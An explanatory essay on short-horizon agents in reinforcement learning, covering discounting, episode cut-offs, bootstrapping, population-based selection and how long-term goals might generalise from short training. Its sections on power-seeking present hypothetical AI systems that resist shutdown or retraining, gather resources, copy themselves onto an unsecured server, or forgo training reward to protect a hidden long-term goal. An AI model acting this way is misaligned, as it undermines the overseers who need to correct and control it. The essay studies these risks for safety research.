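# Short-horizon agents and how long-term goals can arise from small-scale training

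## What short-horizon agents are and why the scale of goals matters

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome. A short-horizon agent's goals cover only nearby outcomes, such as results within the next few minutes, or within one day and one building. Developers train most agents on tasks of about that size because they cannot run a ten-year business thousands of times to compare managers. They then put the agent to work in a much larger world with no fixed end point, where it may ignore the distant effects of its actions or pursue distant effects that nobody trained it to pursue. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described the problem in roughly these terms in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), an essay series on the risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas.

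Suppose a company trains an agent to manage a bottling plant, using a simulator that runs one day-long shift at a time. At the end of each shift, the simulator scores the agent on the number of crates shipped and resets the plant to its starting state. Motors take months to wear out, so the simulator doesn't model wear. After a few hundred thousand shifts, the agent is excellent, and the company puts it in charge of a real plant for six years.

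The real plant has no reset, and its motors do wear. A manager that cares only about today's crates will run them hot every day until they fail. But the agent might instead have come to care about crates in general, in which case it will look after the motors, and it may also take an interest in who could switch it off in its third year. In the simulator both managers would have done the same things and earned the same score. (Had the simulator included wear, a manager that nursed the motors would have shipped slightly less, and training would have pushed a little against it.)

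Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains agents by trial and error, has standard names for the parts of this story. The score is the *reward*. One bounded run of the task, from opening to reset, is an *episode*. The training algorithm makes actions more likely when more reward followed them, and it usually weights later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay:

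G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the manager acts once a minute and γ is 0.99, a crate that leaves at the end of an eight-hour shift has a weight of 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.008, when the algorithm evaluates the first action of the day. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight to about 0.62. Without discounting, every minute of the shift counts equally, but the next day still doesn't count, because the sum of rewards ends at the reset.

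All of this describes the training algorithm, not necessarily what the agent wants. Ngo distinguishes an agent's *design objective*, which is what evolution or a developer selected it to do well at, from the *agent's goal*, which is what the agent itself aims at when it chooses between plans. Insects maintain complex societies without knowing it, and an agent could likewise play the stock market very well without understanding how its trades affect society. The manager's design objective is crates by evening. Its own goal might be the same, or a high score, or crates at any time and place, or it might have no goal, only many good habits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a workable criterion: a system has goals in the relevant sense if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some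 favoured set of outcomes.

How the manager behaves in the real plant depends on how it *generalises* from the simulator. In machine learning, saying that a model "generalises" usually means that it does well on new data, so the word can misleadingly sound like praise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more neutral meaning in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), a collection of exchanges between Ngo and his early readers. Under his definition, a system generalises to X if it does X in situations unlike its training, whether or not X was the right thing to do. The manager that wrecks its motors and the one that plots to stay in charge have therefore both generalised.

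### Three things that "horizon" can mean

People use "horizon" to mean how far ahead the training rewards reach, how far ahead an agent can plan, or how far ahead it cares about outcomes. Mixing up these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the reach of the rewards as the *incentivised episode*, the stretch of time after an action over which training directly punishes the model for failing to optimise. If training runs from January to the end of June, this stretch cannot exceed six months, because no later consequence influenced an update, and it may be far shorter. Carlsmith contrasts it with the *intuitive episode*, the natural unit that the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, but somebody has to check. If the bottling simulator carried unsold stock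 over from one shift to the next, Monday's decisions would affect Tuesday's reward, and depending on the algorithm, the incentivised episode could be longer than the shift.

An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it can predict and plan competently, whatever it cares about. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo described general intelligence as including the ability to act coherently over days, weeks or months, which is a form of competence. The evaluation group METR's task horizon, the length of job a model can finish, also measures competence.

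An agent's *goal horizon* is how far ahead it cares about outcomes, where "cares" means only that the prospect of an outcome can change what the agent does. In people, foresight and concern usually occur together. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in the *Commentary* that we probably predict what the world will be like in ten years because we have preferences about it, and that software shows no such link. A program that extrapolates the price of solar panels predicts the future, but nobody would say it wants panels to be cheap. Garfinkel allowed that the link might be stronger in more advanced systems, or in ones that developers train differently.

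All three can differ in the bottling plant. Suppose the manager was trained on one-day shifts but had also learned from every maintenance manual on the internet. It could predict in October that the main conveyor will seize in March. If its goal horizon is a day, it will report the date if asked but do nothing to prevent the failure. Now suppose a different manager, with the same training, wants crates over the whole six years but cannot predict anything past next week. It will behave much like a short-horizon agent, though it might keep more spare parts and cash on hand. In both cases, the training rewards covered only one day. Carlsmith makes the same point with a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, which could in principle learn to want as many gold coins as possible over all time.

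This makes an agent's behaviour harder to interpret. If a manager lets its motors burn out, a visitor to the plant could not tell whether it was unable to foresee the failure or did not care about it. Better foresight would fix the first problem but not the second. It would also change the manager that has long-term wants but limited foresight, which looks harmless only while its foresight stays limited.

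### Scale as one ingredient of agency

Ngo's own word for the property in question is "scale", and it comes as one of six traits that together make a system goal-directed. Put briefly, such a system

- understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it (self-awareness);
- considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones (planning);
- judges those plans by the value of their outcomes (consequentialism);
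- takes into account effects across large distances and long stretches of time (scale);
- is internally unified behind the plan it judges best (coherence);
- adapts the plan as circumstances change (flexibility).

Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo says a satellite navigator has some consequentialism, because it sends drivers around congestion, but not much of the other traits. He does not claim the list is complete or precise.

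The scale of a goal, then, is how far away in time and space an outcome can lie and still affect the agent's choices. On agents that lack it Ngo is cautious: those that care only about small-scale events "may ignore the long-term effects of their actions". He then adds the remark on which the whole subject turns. Since agents always train in small-scale environments, they can acquire large-scale goals only by generalisation. No simulated shift ever rewarded the manager for what happened in year three, so if it does care about year three, that concern must have grown out of something it learned about single days. (Ngo thinks this kind of extension likely, for reasons that have to do with how concepts stretch to new cases.)

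A reader of the essay asked what it meant for a choice to be "sensitive" to distant effects. Ngo answered that he meant only that the agent's expectations about far-off or large-scale effects sometimes change what it chooses now. This is a low bar since, as the same reader replied, a system that looks to the long term in one odd case is very different from one that focuses on it.

Whether a goal is large-scale depends partly on how the agent thinks about it, and not only on distance, as Ngo acknowledged in the discussion under *AGI safety from first principles*. Suppose an AI is rewarded each time it solves a maths problem, and can do nothing except think during training. It might learn the goal of solving maths problems by thinking about them, or the goal of solving them by any means possible, including seizing more computers. Ngo would call only the second goal large-scale, although the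 problems are the same, and he conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad word. A person who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if they discover that this somehow requires world peace, because the goal came with an unspoken context that no longer holds. For a task like managing one specific factory, Ngo thought a goal bounded by such a context was more natural, but he was quite unsure which kind of goal training would produce by default.

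It seems useful to distinguish the scale of an agent's goals from its degree of agency, because the bounded and unbounded managers could be equally clever, flexible and good at planning. One commenter would have described all this as degrees of agency without mentioning goals, and that view has some merit. Ngo and colleagues later settled on the term "broadly-scoped goals", meaning goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. This definition includes the complication, but it groups several different properties together.

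Garfinkel's measure of agency gives even more weight to how distant a system's goals are. He considers a system more of an agent the more useful it is to explain its behaviour by its goals, the further in the future those goals lie, and the further they lie outside the domain in which the system acts. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. It makes sense to say that AlphaGo is trying to win its current game, but little sense to credit it with aims that outlast the game or concern anything besides Go, and it takes no action elsewhere to improve its chances of winning. Garfinkel therefore considers AlphaGo only slightly an agent, despite its skill. People also fall short of full agency on this measure, since some of what they do, such as watching television for an evening, serves no long-term plan. A bottling manager whose concern ends at closing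 time would score close to AlphaGo, and one that bought shares in its electricity supplier to help next year's output would score much higher.

### Why power-seeking depends on scale

AI safety researchers worry about the difference because of an argument that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, in a wide range of situations. The usual examples are staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving technology and improving oneself. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes Bostrom's argument that even a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove anyone who might interfere. It could never finish the task, because pi has infinitely many decimals.

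The argument requires goals with no end point, or something like them. Ngo says the step from convergent aims to dangerous behaviour applies only to agents whose final goals are large-scale enough to benefit from those aims, and which go on pursuing them even when the results are extreme. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive, but only until it has delivered the coffee.

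Suppose the manager of the bottling plant could take over a supplier by giving up five days' worth of output, and the takeover would raise daily output by 1 per cent from day 30 onwards. The deal would break even on day 530. For a manager that counts only today's crates, it is a pure loss, while a manager that counts all six years comes out nearly 17 days of output ahead. Most ways of gaining power likewise require a sacrifice now for a return later. A longer horizon also gives the manager more reason to stay switched on. The one-day manager has a reason to avoid shutdown at noon but none at closing time, whereas the six-year manager has a reason every day until the contract ends, and perhaps a reason to get the contract extended.

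Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of the thesis in 2021. As Ngo and colleagues summarise it, the result defines a state's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and shows that in a wide class of environments the optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move toward high-power states. Value here means future reward, so having many options is worth little to an agent with almost no reward still to come. The theorem is also about randomly chosen rewards, so it doesn't show which goals a training process will produce. Garfinkel had made a similar objection to the classic arguments, which he said show that most possible agents with large-scale goals would behave badly but don't explain why anyone would build one. Asked about the connection, Ngo said he had mostly wanted a definition of agency that allowed for highly agentic systems without large-scale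 goals.

Philosophers have also disputed individual convergent aims. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its current goals. If they are right, a long-term manager has one less reason to resist retraining, but it still has the same reasons to gather resources.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who commented on Ngo's drafts, doubted that small goals offer much protection. He imagined a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach Reno quickly, lawfully and safely. While waiting at a traffic light, it copies itself onto an unsecured server, on the remote chance that the world is a simulation and the copy can strike a deal with whoever runs it to shorten the road. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work, replied that this car still seemed unbounded in an important way, because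 it would pursue an improvement however unlikely it was to succeed. Tallinn seems right, and this is the same complication Ngo raised. The trip lasts a few hours, but nothing limits what the car will consider in order to complete it. Kokotajlo called his own arguments on this point shaky.

His other objection is harder to answer. He argued that the Europeans who conquered the Americas did not need long-term goals or an unlimited appetite for resources. They had overwhelming power and cared little about the people living there, so even a slight preference for a little more money was enough. Ngo agreed and said he planned to rework his argument to allow for this. A short goal horizon therefore prevents only some harms. It removes the manager's reason to accumulate power over years and to resist people who might replace it, but a manager that counts only crates could still poison the river behind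 the plant in a single shift.

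## What training on short episodes rewards and what it ignores

A reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn about an action's consequences only from the rewards it adds up afterwards. REINFORCE, one of the oldest of these algorithms, makes the bookkeeping easy to follow. The agent's *policy* is a function with adjustable parameters θ that gives each available action a probability in the current situation. The agent plays through an episode by drawing actions from these probabilities, and the algorithm records the reward at every step up to the last one, step n. It then computes a *return* for each action, the same discounted sum as before, but starting at that action and stopping when the episode ends:

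Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

Finally, it adjusts the parameters once for every action the agent took:

θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The *gradient*, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ. The return determines how far they move and whether they move forwards or backwards along that direction, while α is a small constant that limits the size of each step. After many thousands of episodes, the actions that tended to precede high returns have become common.

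These formulas include no rewards after rₙ. If an action causes a fire that starts one step after the episode ends, the update is exactly the same as it would have been without the fire.

Suppose the manager of the bottling plant can skip cleaning a filling nozzle. Skipping gains 10 crates now, but 50 steps later the nozzle clogs and costs 100. Cleaning it gains and loses nothing. The return that the algorithm credits to skipping depends on how it counts:

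| How training counts rewards | Weight of the later cost | Return for skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step episode, any discount factor | 0 | +10 |
| No cut-off, γ = 0.9 | about 0.5 | about +9.5 |
| No cut-off, γ = 0.99 | about 60 | about −50 |
| No cut-off, no discounting | 100 | −90 |

Training on 20-step episodes teaches the manager to leave the nozzle dirty, and so does training on unlimited episodes with a discount factor of 0.9. The manager learns to clean only if the discount factor is above about 0.955, where the discounted cost of the clog equals the 10 crates gained by skipping. Discounting never reduces a cost to zero, so a large enough cost can still change what the manager learns. At 0.9, cleaning would be worthwhile if the clog cost more than about 1,940 crates. A cut-off at step 20 removes all later costs, so the manager would learn to skip cleaning even if the clog destroyed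 the whole plant.

An agent that can tell when the episode will end may learn to delay penalties until after that point. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a tiny game in which the agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for the jump, then loses 1 point for every step in the trap. An agent with a clock can learn to wait and jump on the final step, so the episode ends before the penalties begin. Without a clock it cannot time the jump, so the best it can do is stay put. The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to travel forwards. With 300-step episodes and a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained a little distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

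A cut-off hides delayed benefits as well as delayed costs, which is why short episodes appeal to people who worry about power-seeking. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proves a version of this for an AI adviser that can spend a round building up its influence instead of answering. If a reset wipes out the influence every τ rounds, building it pays only when τ is greater than

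τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

where ε̂ is a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on the discount factor. If ε̂ were 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the threshold would be about 70 rounds. Below a certain discount factor, building influence never pays, however long the episode. The proof assumes that influence doesn't fade between resets. It also shows the limits of the safeguard, since the reset does nothing to restrain influence within an episode, and over enough rounds that influence can grow almost to its maximum.

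### Which episode counts

Developers may think of one shift as an episode, but Carlsmith's incentivised episode, the period over which an action's consequences can affect later updates, may be longer than this intuitive episode. Finding out requires examining the algorithm and preferably running an experiment too.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that faces the same choice every day. It can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. After talking to several people who know reinforcement learning better than he does, Carlsmith concluded that simple REINFORCE-type algorithms do not train the agent to be generous, even though generous habits lead to rich days and rich days produce a lot of reward. He called his understanding hazy, though, and still worried that the update might strengthen the generosity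 that led to a rich day, because an agent that starts on one gets more reward than it expected whatever it does.

In the simplest case, training on one day at a time seems to favour selfishness, even though generosity makes the next day richer. Suppose the agent is selfish half the time. On a rich day it receives 11 for being selfish and 10 for being generous, while on a poor day it receives 1 for being selfish and 0 for being generous. When the agent is generous on a rich day, the algorithm strengthens generosity in proportion to 10. But the agent is selfish on rich days just as often, and the algorithm then strengthens selfishness in proportion to 11. Over many days the tens cancel, leaving the same small push towards selfishness as on poor days. Yesterday's gift raises the reward for both actions equally, and on average the gradient depends only on the difference between the two rewards.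 Carlsmith likens such algorithms to causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects.

(Information about the far future can also enter through an overseer who rewards plans that look good in the long run. Carlsmith does not count such forecasts as lengthening the incentivised episode, because the consequences themselves have not yet happened.)

### The basic argument against goals that outlast the episode

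A *beyond-episode goal* is a goal about outcomes after the incentivised episode ends. Carlsmith gives a reason not to expect one. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to have such a goal, because a model that ignores everything after the episode can earn just as much reward. Training also penalises the goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. He imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve it some time in the next century, having calculated that this gives better odds of an eventual solution. The letter earns no reward, so the training update makes the model less likely to write such letters.

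However, the penalty only works if the two aims conflict, and in a simulator without motor wear they never do for the long-term manager. Even where conflicts exist, they may be rare. If one shift in a thousand offered a trade-off between today and next year, and the long-term manager gave up 5 crates each time, its average loss would be 0.005 crates per shift. Ordinary variation between shifts would be much larger than that. Carlsmith uses the term *slack* for the room that training leaves for goals that perform slightly worse than the best possible ones.

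Training on short episodes can still penalise a long-term goal in two ways. A model that puts effort into thinking about the distant future has less left for the task, which can lower its reward even when the task offers no explicit choice between reward now and gains later. Developers can also create that choice on purpose, by offering gold coins now or more gold coins later and penalising the model when it waits. Carlsmith expects this to work better before the model understands that it is in training. After that, it may turn down the later coins to protect its long-term goal.

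The incentivised episode is a stretch of calendar time, but a model might instead keep track of simulated steps, words or keystrokes. These don't correspond to fixed amounts of calendar time, because a training run can pause over a weekend and a user can take a week to answer a message. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that has learned to finish every job within 100 clicks or keystrokes. Its training doesn't determine how many days that limit covers in the real world. He thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since a within-episode goal has to stay within one particular stretch of calendar time. But a goal can stay within the episode without referring to time at all. For example, a model's goal might be to give an honest answer, with no further goal about what happens afterwards.

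The argument is somewhat reassuring, especially when long-term goals visibly interfere with the task. It offers little reassurance about a model that acquires such goals for other reasons, perhaps because they are simpler to learn, and never has occasion to act on them in training. It also depends on the reward signal covering only the period the developers think it covers.

### Counting rewards beyond a time limit

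Many algorithms don't wait for the end of the episode to add up rewards. They train a second function, a *value estimate* v̂(s), to predict the return from situation s onwards, and they train it partly on its own later predictions. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm moves v̂(s) closer to

r + γv̂(s′)

At a time limit the programmer has to choose what to do with the second term. Dropping it means that everything after the limit counts as zero. Pardo and colleagues consider this right for tasks that really do end at a fixed time, provided the agent can see how much time is left. But often the limit is only a convenience: developers reset the environment so that the agent gets more varied experience, although they want it to run indefinitely later on. In that case Pardo and colleagues keep the term,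 treating the reset as an interruption. A 20-step episode then has the return

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁹r₁₉ + γ²⁰v̂(s₂₀)

The last term can bring the clogged nozzle back into the calculation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 30 steps before the clog has a value of about −74. Discounting this over the first 20 steps gives about −60, the same figure as in the table. The manager now learns to clean the nozzle, even though the episodes are no longer than before.

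This works only if the value estimate already reflects the harm of a dirty nozzle. An episode that begins with a clean nozzle ends long before the clog, so some episodes must begin later. Suppose a few start at step 40, with the nozzle already dirty. They run past step 50 and incur the penalty for the clog, so the algorithm learns to value that starting point at about −90. Episodes that start at step 20 end at step 40 and use that estimate, which gives them a value of about −74. Episodes that start at step 0 can account for the penalty only after this. If no episode starts between steps 31 and 50, the penalty never appears in any reward, so the algorithm can't learn to include it in earlier value estimates.

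The manager's sensors must also distinguish a dirty nozzle from a clean one, or the algorithm will learn a single averaged value for both. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting situations widely when exploration from a fixed start cannot reach enough of them. A neural network will produce a value even for a situation unlike any in its training, but that value is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong.

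Their experiments show that the extra term can make a large difference. A Hopper trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the bootstrapped agent far outperformed the standard one. Another experiment used three-step episodes on a small grid, with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. The standard agent always headed for the nearer prize, while the bootstrapped agent learned to go for the bigger one, even from squares more than three steps away from it.

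Hopping is an easy case, though, because the task repeats. The millionth hop is much like the tenth, so short episodes with varied starts can cover nearly everything the robot needs to know. A bottling plant in its third year, by contrast, may have worn parts, new competitors and changed regulations that none of the simulator's one-day shifts included. Bootstrapping can link consequences that the learner has encountered separately, but it can't add ones the learner has never encountered.

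It also makes the incentivised episode harder to define. After the reset at step 20, the clog that this particular action would have caused never happens, so strictly the update doesn't respond to it. It responds to a forecast assembled from other episodes. On Carlsmith's definition, which leaves out forecasts, the episode might still be 20 steps long. But an accurate forecast moves the parameters just as the real cost would, and anyone trying to predict what the manager will learn had better include it. (A training method called *MONA* (2025) deliberately keeps the future value of an action out of the update.)

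### Selection between learners

Developers often train many versions of an agent and keep the best, which adds a second level of selection. Carlsmith describes a simplified case in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the one that does best in the final game. This selection would favour an agent that sacrificed its early games to become stronger in the last one, even if each update were based only on the game just played.

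In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this kind of selection can make learners that are meant to be short-sighted act far-sightedly. They call an incentive *hidden* when a behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not adopt it more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Their "unit tests" are extremely simple environments in which a learner that responds to the incentive should show it clearly.

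One test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more reward at the current step than cooperating. But an agent that always defects gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a properly short-sighted learner should defect, and defecting counts as a pass.

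Plain REINFORCE almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, at intervals of a few steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also makes small random changes to the learning rates. The rewards and the discount factor were unchanged, and the procedure ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval. Even so, learners in large populations with short intervals often cooperated.

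The other test involves prediction instead of action. The learner has to guess two random numbers that are each zero on average, so its best guess is zero for both. However, a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Again, the plain learner did not make such guesses, while population-based training often produced learners that did.

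Cooperation arises partly because selection is based on results over a longer period than each individual update is. But Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even when they applied selection after every step, so there had to be another cause. They suggest a correlation between present and past cooperation, where a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and is benefiting from it. A lone defector among cooperators gains ½, and the procedure copies it. At the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its reward to −½, and it is due for replacement.

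Two further experiments tested these causes separately. The first isolated the longer time scale by replacing population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over each interval. Learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. The second tested the correlation using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. There was no selection between learners, and the discount factor was again 0, but in 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time.

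Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. When an agent tends to repeat its last move, most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while many of its defections follow defection and earn −½. Defection therefore looks no better than cooperation on average, although it would earn more at any given step. In Carlsmith's example of rich and poor days, REINFORCE correctly ignores yesterday's gift because the gift raises the reward for both actions, but Q-learning can credit an action with the effect of the days on which the agent chose it.

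Each Q-learning run began just after a cooperative move, and the agent started with one artificial memory of a defection that went badly. Without these starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. Once established, though, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now for more later, the later reward goes to whichever learner comes next. This brought behaviour in both tests close to that of the plain learners, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative.

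Krueger and colleagues then built a simplified model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users return more often when the top article interests them more. The recommender learns only to predict clicks. Adding selection among 20 recommenders made accuracy improve faster, but it also sped up changes in users' tastes and in the mix of users. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, and it caused less change below that level. Context swapping did not help, probably because the copies of the site drifted apart and came to need different recommendations. The researchers had built the changing tastes into the model,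 so the experiment is evidence that selection can amplify such changes, but not that real news sites behave this way.

All these learners are tiny, and the prisoner's dilemma policy has a single parameter. But the same mechanism would apply to a bottling simulator that carries unsold stock from one day to the next. Plain REINFORCE with one-day returns would give Monday's decisions no credit for Tuesday's sales. If the company trained a hundred managers and kept the one that did best on Friday, it would favour those that had built up stock during the week. Carlsmith thinks such outer layers of selection may be much weaker than gradient descent, especially informal ones such as researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the one that works. This is plausible when people make a few dozen choices and gradient descent makes millions of updates, but it is less reassuring for population-based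 training, which copies whole sets of parameters many times within a single run.

### Would an oracle plan across episodes?

A similar question came up in the comments on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, but it might learn to manipulate the people who read its answers. A counterfactual oracle avoids this by learning only in episodes in which nobody reads the answer. Instead, an automatic system scores the answer against a correct one from an independent source. People use the oracle's answers in separate episodes, when it isn't learning, as a commenter explained in the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*. The oracle then has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers in the current training episode, but it might still try to make later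 episodes easier.

A commenter named Ofer described a crude algorithm that would encourage a model to make its future episodes easier. If the model fails an episode, the algorithm scrambles all its parameters, and if it succeeds, the algorithm leaves them unchanged. After a very long time, the surviving model will be one that succeeds episode after episode, including by arranging easy episodes for itself if it can. Dai thought that gradient descent would behave differently. The gradient for today's episode leads away from any parameters that increase today's error, even if they would reduce tomorrow's.

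Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training could still produce a model that optimizes across episodes if such models are simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted that this would last, because some of the model's parameters presumably control how far ahead it optimizes, and gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the model optimized only for the current episode. Hubinger disagreed, pointing out that ordinary reinforcement learning applies a discount factor between the steps of an episode but no separate discount between episodes. A model whose actions can affect later episodes might naturally keep applying the discounting it has learned beyond the end of the current episode.

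Dai and Hubinger were partly talking about different systems. Dai meant an oracle that gives one answer per episode, so it has no sequence of steps from which to learn a discount. Hubinger was describing agents that act over many steps. For the oracle, Dai's argument seems stronger as long as concern for later episodes makes its current answers worse. If that concern doesn't affect its current answers, there is no gradient to remove it, and Hubinger's worry still applies.

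Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce a policy with a given property than one without it. Ofer's algorithm is clearly more likely to produce policies that help future episodes, since no others survive for long. Christiano said that most algorithms in common use roughly maximise reward per episode, but he knew of no mechanical way to check this for a new one. Ofer accepted that his argument did not apply to gradient descent but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. The results with population-based training, which is partly evolutionary, support his view.

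### Why pretraining ignores the consequences of a model's outputs

Large language models get most of their knowledge from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". When the model reaches "is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm scores the model on the probability it gave "Paris", then feeds in "Paris" as the next input whatever the model predicted. The model's predictions therefore can't change what it has to predict later, and pretraining ignores any effect they might have had on later text. For example, a model can't make a story easier to predict by steering it towards a dull ending, because the text already contains the ending.

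Next-word prediction still rewards a model for representing the future. Predicting a chess player's next move, for example, is easier if the model works out how the opponent might reply several moves later. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later positions in a text can also draw on computations from earlier ones, so training on an error at the two-hundredth word can change how the model processes the twentieth. After reading "the Eiffel Tower", the model benefits from starting to recall where the tower stands, even if the next word is almost certainly "is". A model with limited capacity may even give up a little accuracy on the next word to prepare for harder ones later. For this reason, Carlsmith warns against treating the prediction of a single token as the incentivised episode. But in pretraining, preparation helps only through the model's internal computations,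 and the model gains nothing from choosing an output for its effect on later text.

Although the reward in short episodes ignores long-term consequences, the model can still write about them. Internet text describes many politicians, generals and company founders who plan decades ahead. A model that predicts them well will produce similar plans, even though pretraining never rewarded it for carrying one out.

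When developers move on to reinforcement learning, the model now writes its own answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the result. An early sentence that makes a good ending easier therefore gets credit for that ending. The update at the beginning of this section applies again, with each token or command as an action and the whole response as the episode. If the task is to repair a large program, the episode can contain hours of work, and the first command gets credit for tests that pass at the end.

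Pretraining can partly reward a model's influence on future text if the model's outputs end up in later training data. A popular model might influence how people write, and so make the next year's text easier for its successors to predict. Ordinary gradient descent would still take each batch of text as given, much as the plain learner did in Krueger and colleagues' prediction test. But if developers repeatedly kept the versions of a model that best predicted text those versions had influenced, they would be selecting partly for influence. When a model predicts text that depends on its own prediction, several self-fulfilling predictions may be equally accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

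## How a goal learned in a small setting can extend to a larger one

Carlsmith uses an example about gold coins to explain when training can separate two goals that differ only in whether they cover what happens after the reset. Suppose a good ten-minute episode brings in 10 coins. An agent that wants coins only in this episode and an agent that wants coins at any time and place both score 10, so the reward favours neither.

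Now the room also contains a savings box, which takes 1 coin and pays back 3 after the episode ends. The agent with the short goal leaves the box alone and scores 10. The agent that wants coins at any time uses the box because doing so leaves it 2 coins ahead, but it scores 9. Training now penalises the second goal by 1 coin per episode.

An agent might also care about later coins, but less than about present ones. If it gives each later coin a weight w, it will use the box only when 3w is greater than 1, so w must be above 1/3. An agent with a weight of 0.3 leaves the box alone, scores 10 and avoids the penalty. In general, a box that returns k coins for one reveals only weights above 1/k. An agent with a weight of 0.01 would therefore look short-sighted unless it was offered more than 100 coins for one, even though it would give up 10 coins today for 10,000 next year.

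The strength of the penalty also depends on how often the agent already uses the box. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability p of using it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average score is then 10 − p, and its slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p). The slope is −0.25 for an agent that uses the box half the time, but only about −0.01 for one that uses it 99 times in 100, because that agent rarely makes the higher-scoring choice of leaving the box alone, so training has few chances to reinforce it.

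If the penalty works, the agent uses the savings box less. Training might cause this by lowering w, or by teaching the agent to avoid savings boxes while leaving its interest in next year's coins unchanged. The outcome depends on how the agent represents what it is doing.

### How concepts carry a goal further

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that an agent frames its goals in whatever concepts it has, rather than as a formula that gives a value to every possible state of the world. These concepts may refer to outcomes, rules of conduct or the agent's own thinking. If they adjust to new circumstances, the goals adjust with them. Ngo says this process is difficult to describe and that any description is speculative, but he sketches some ways it could happen.

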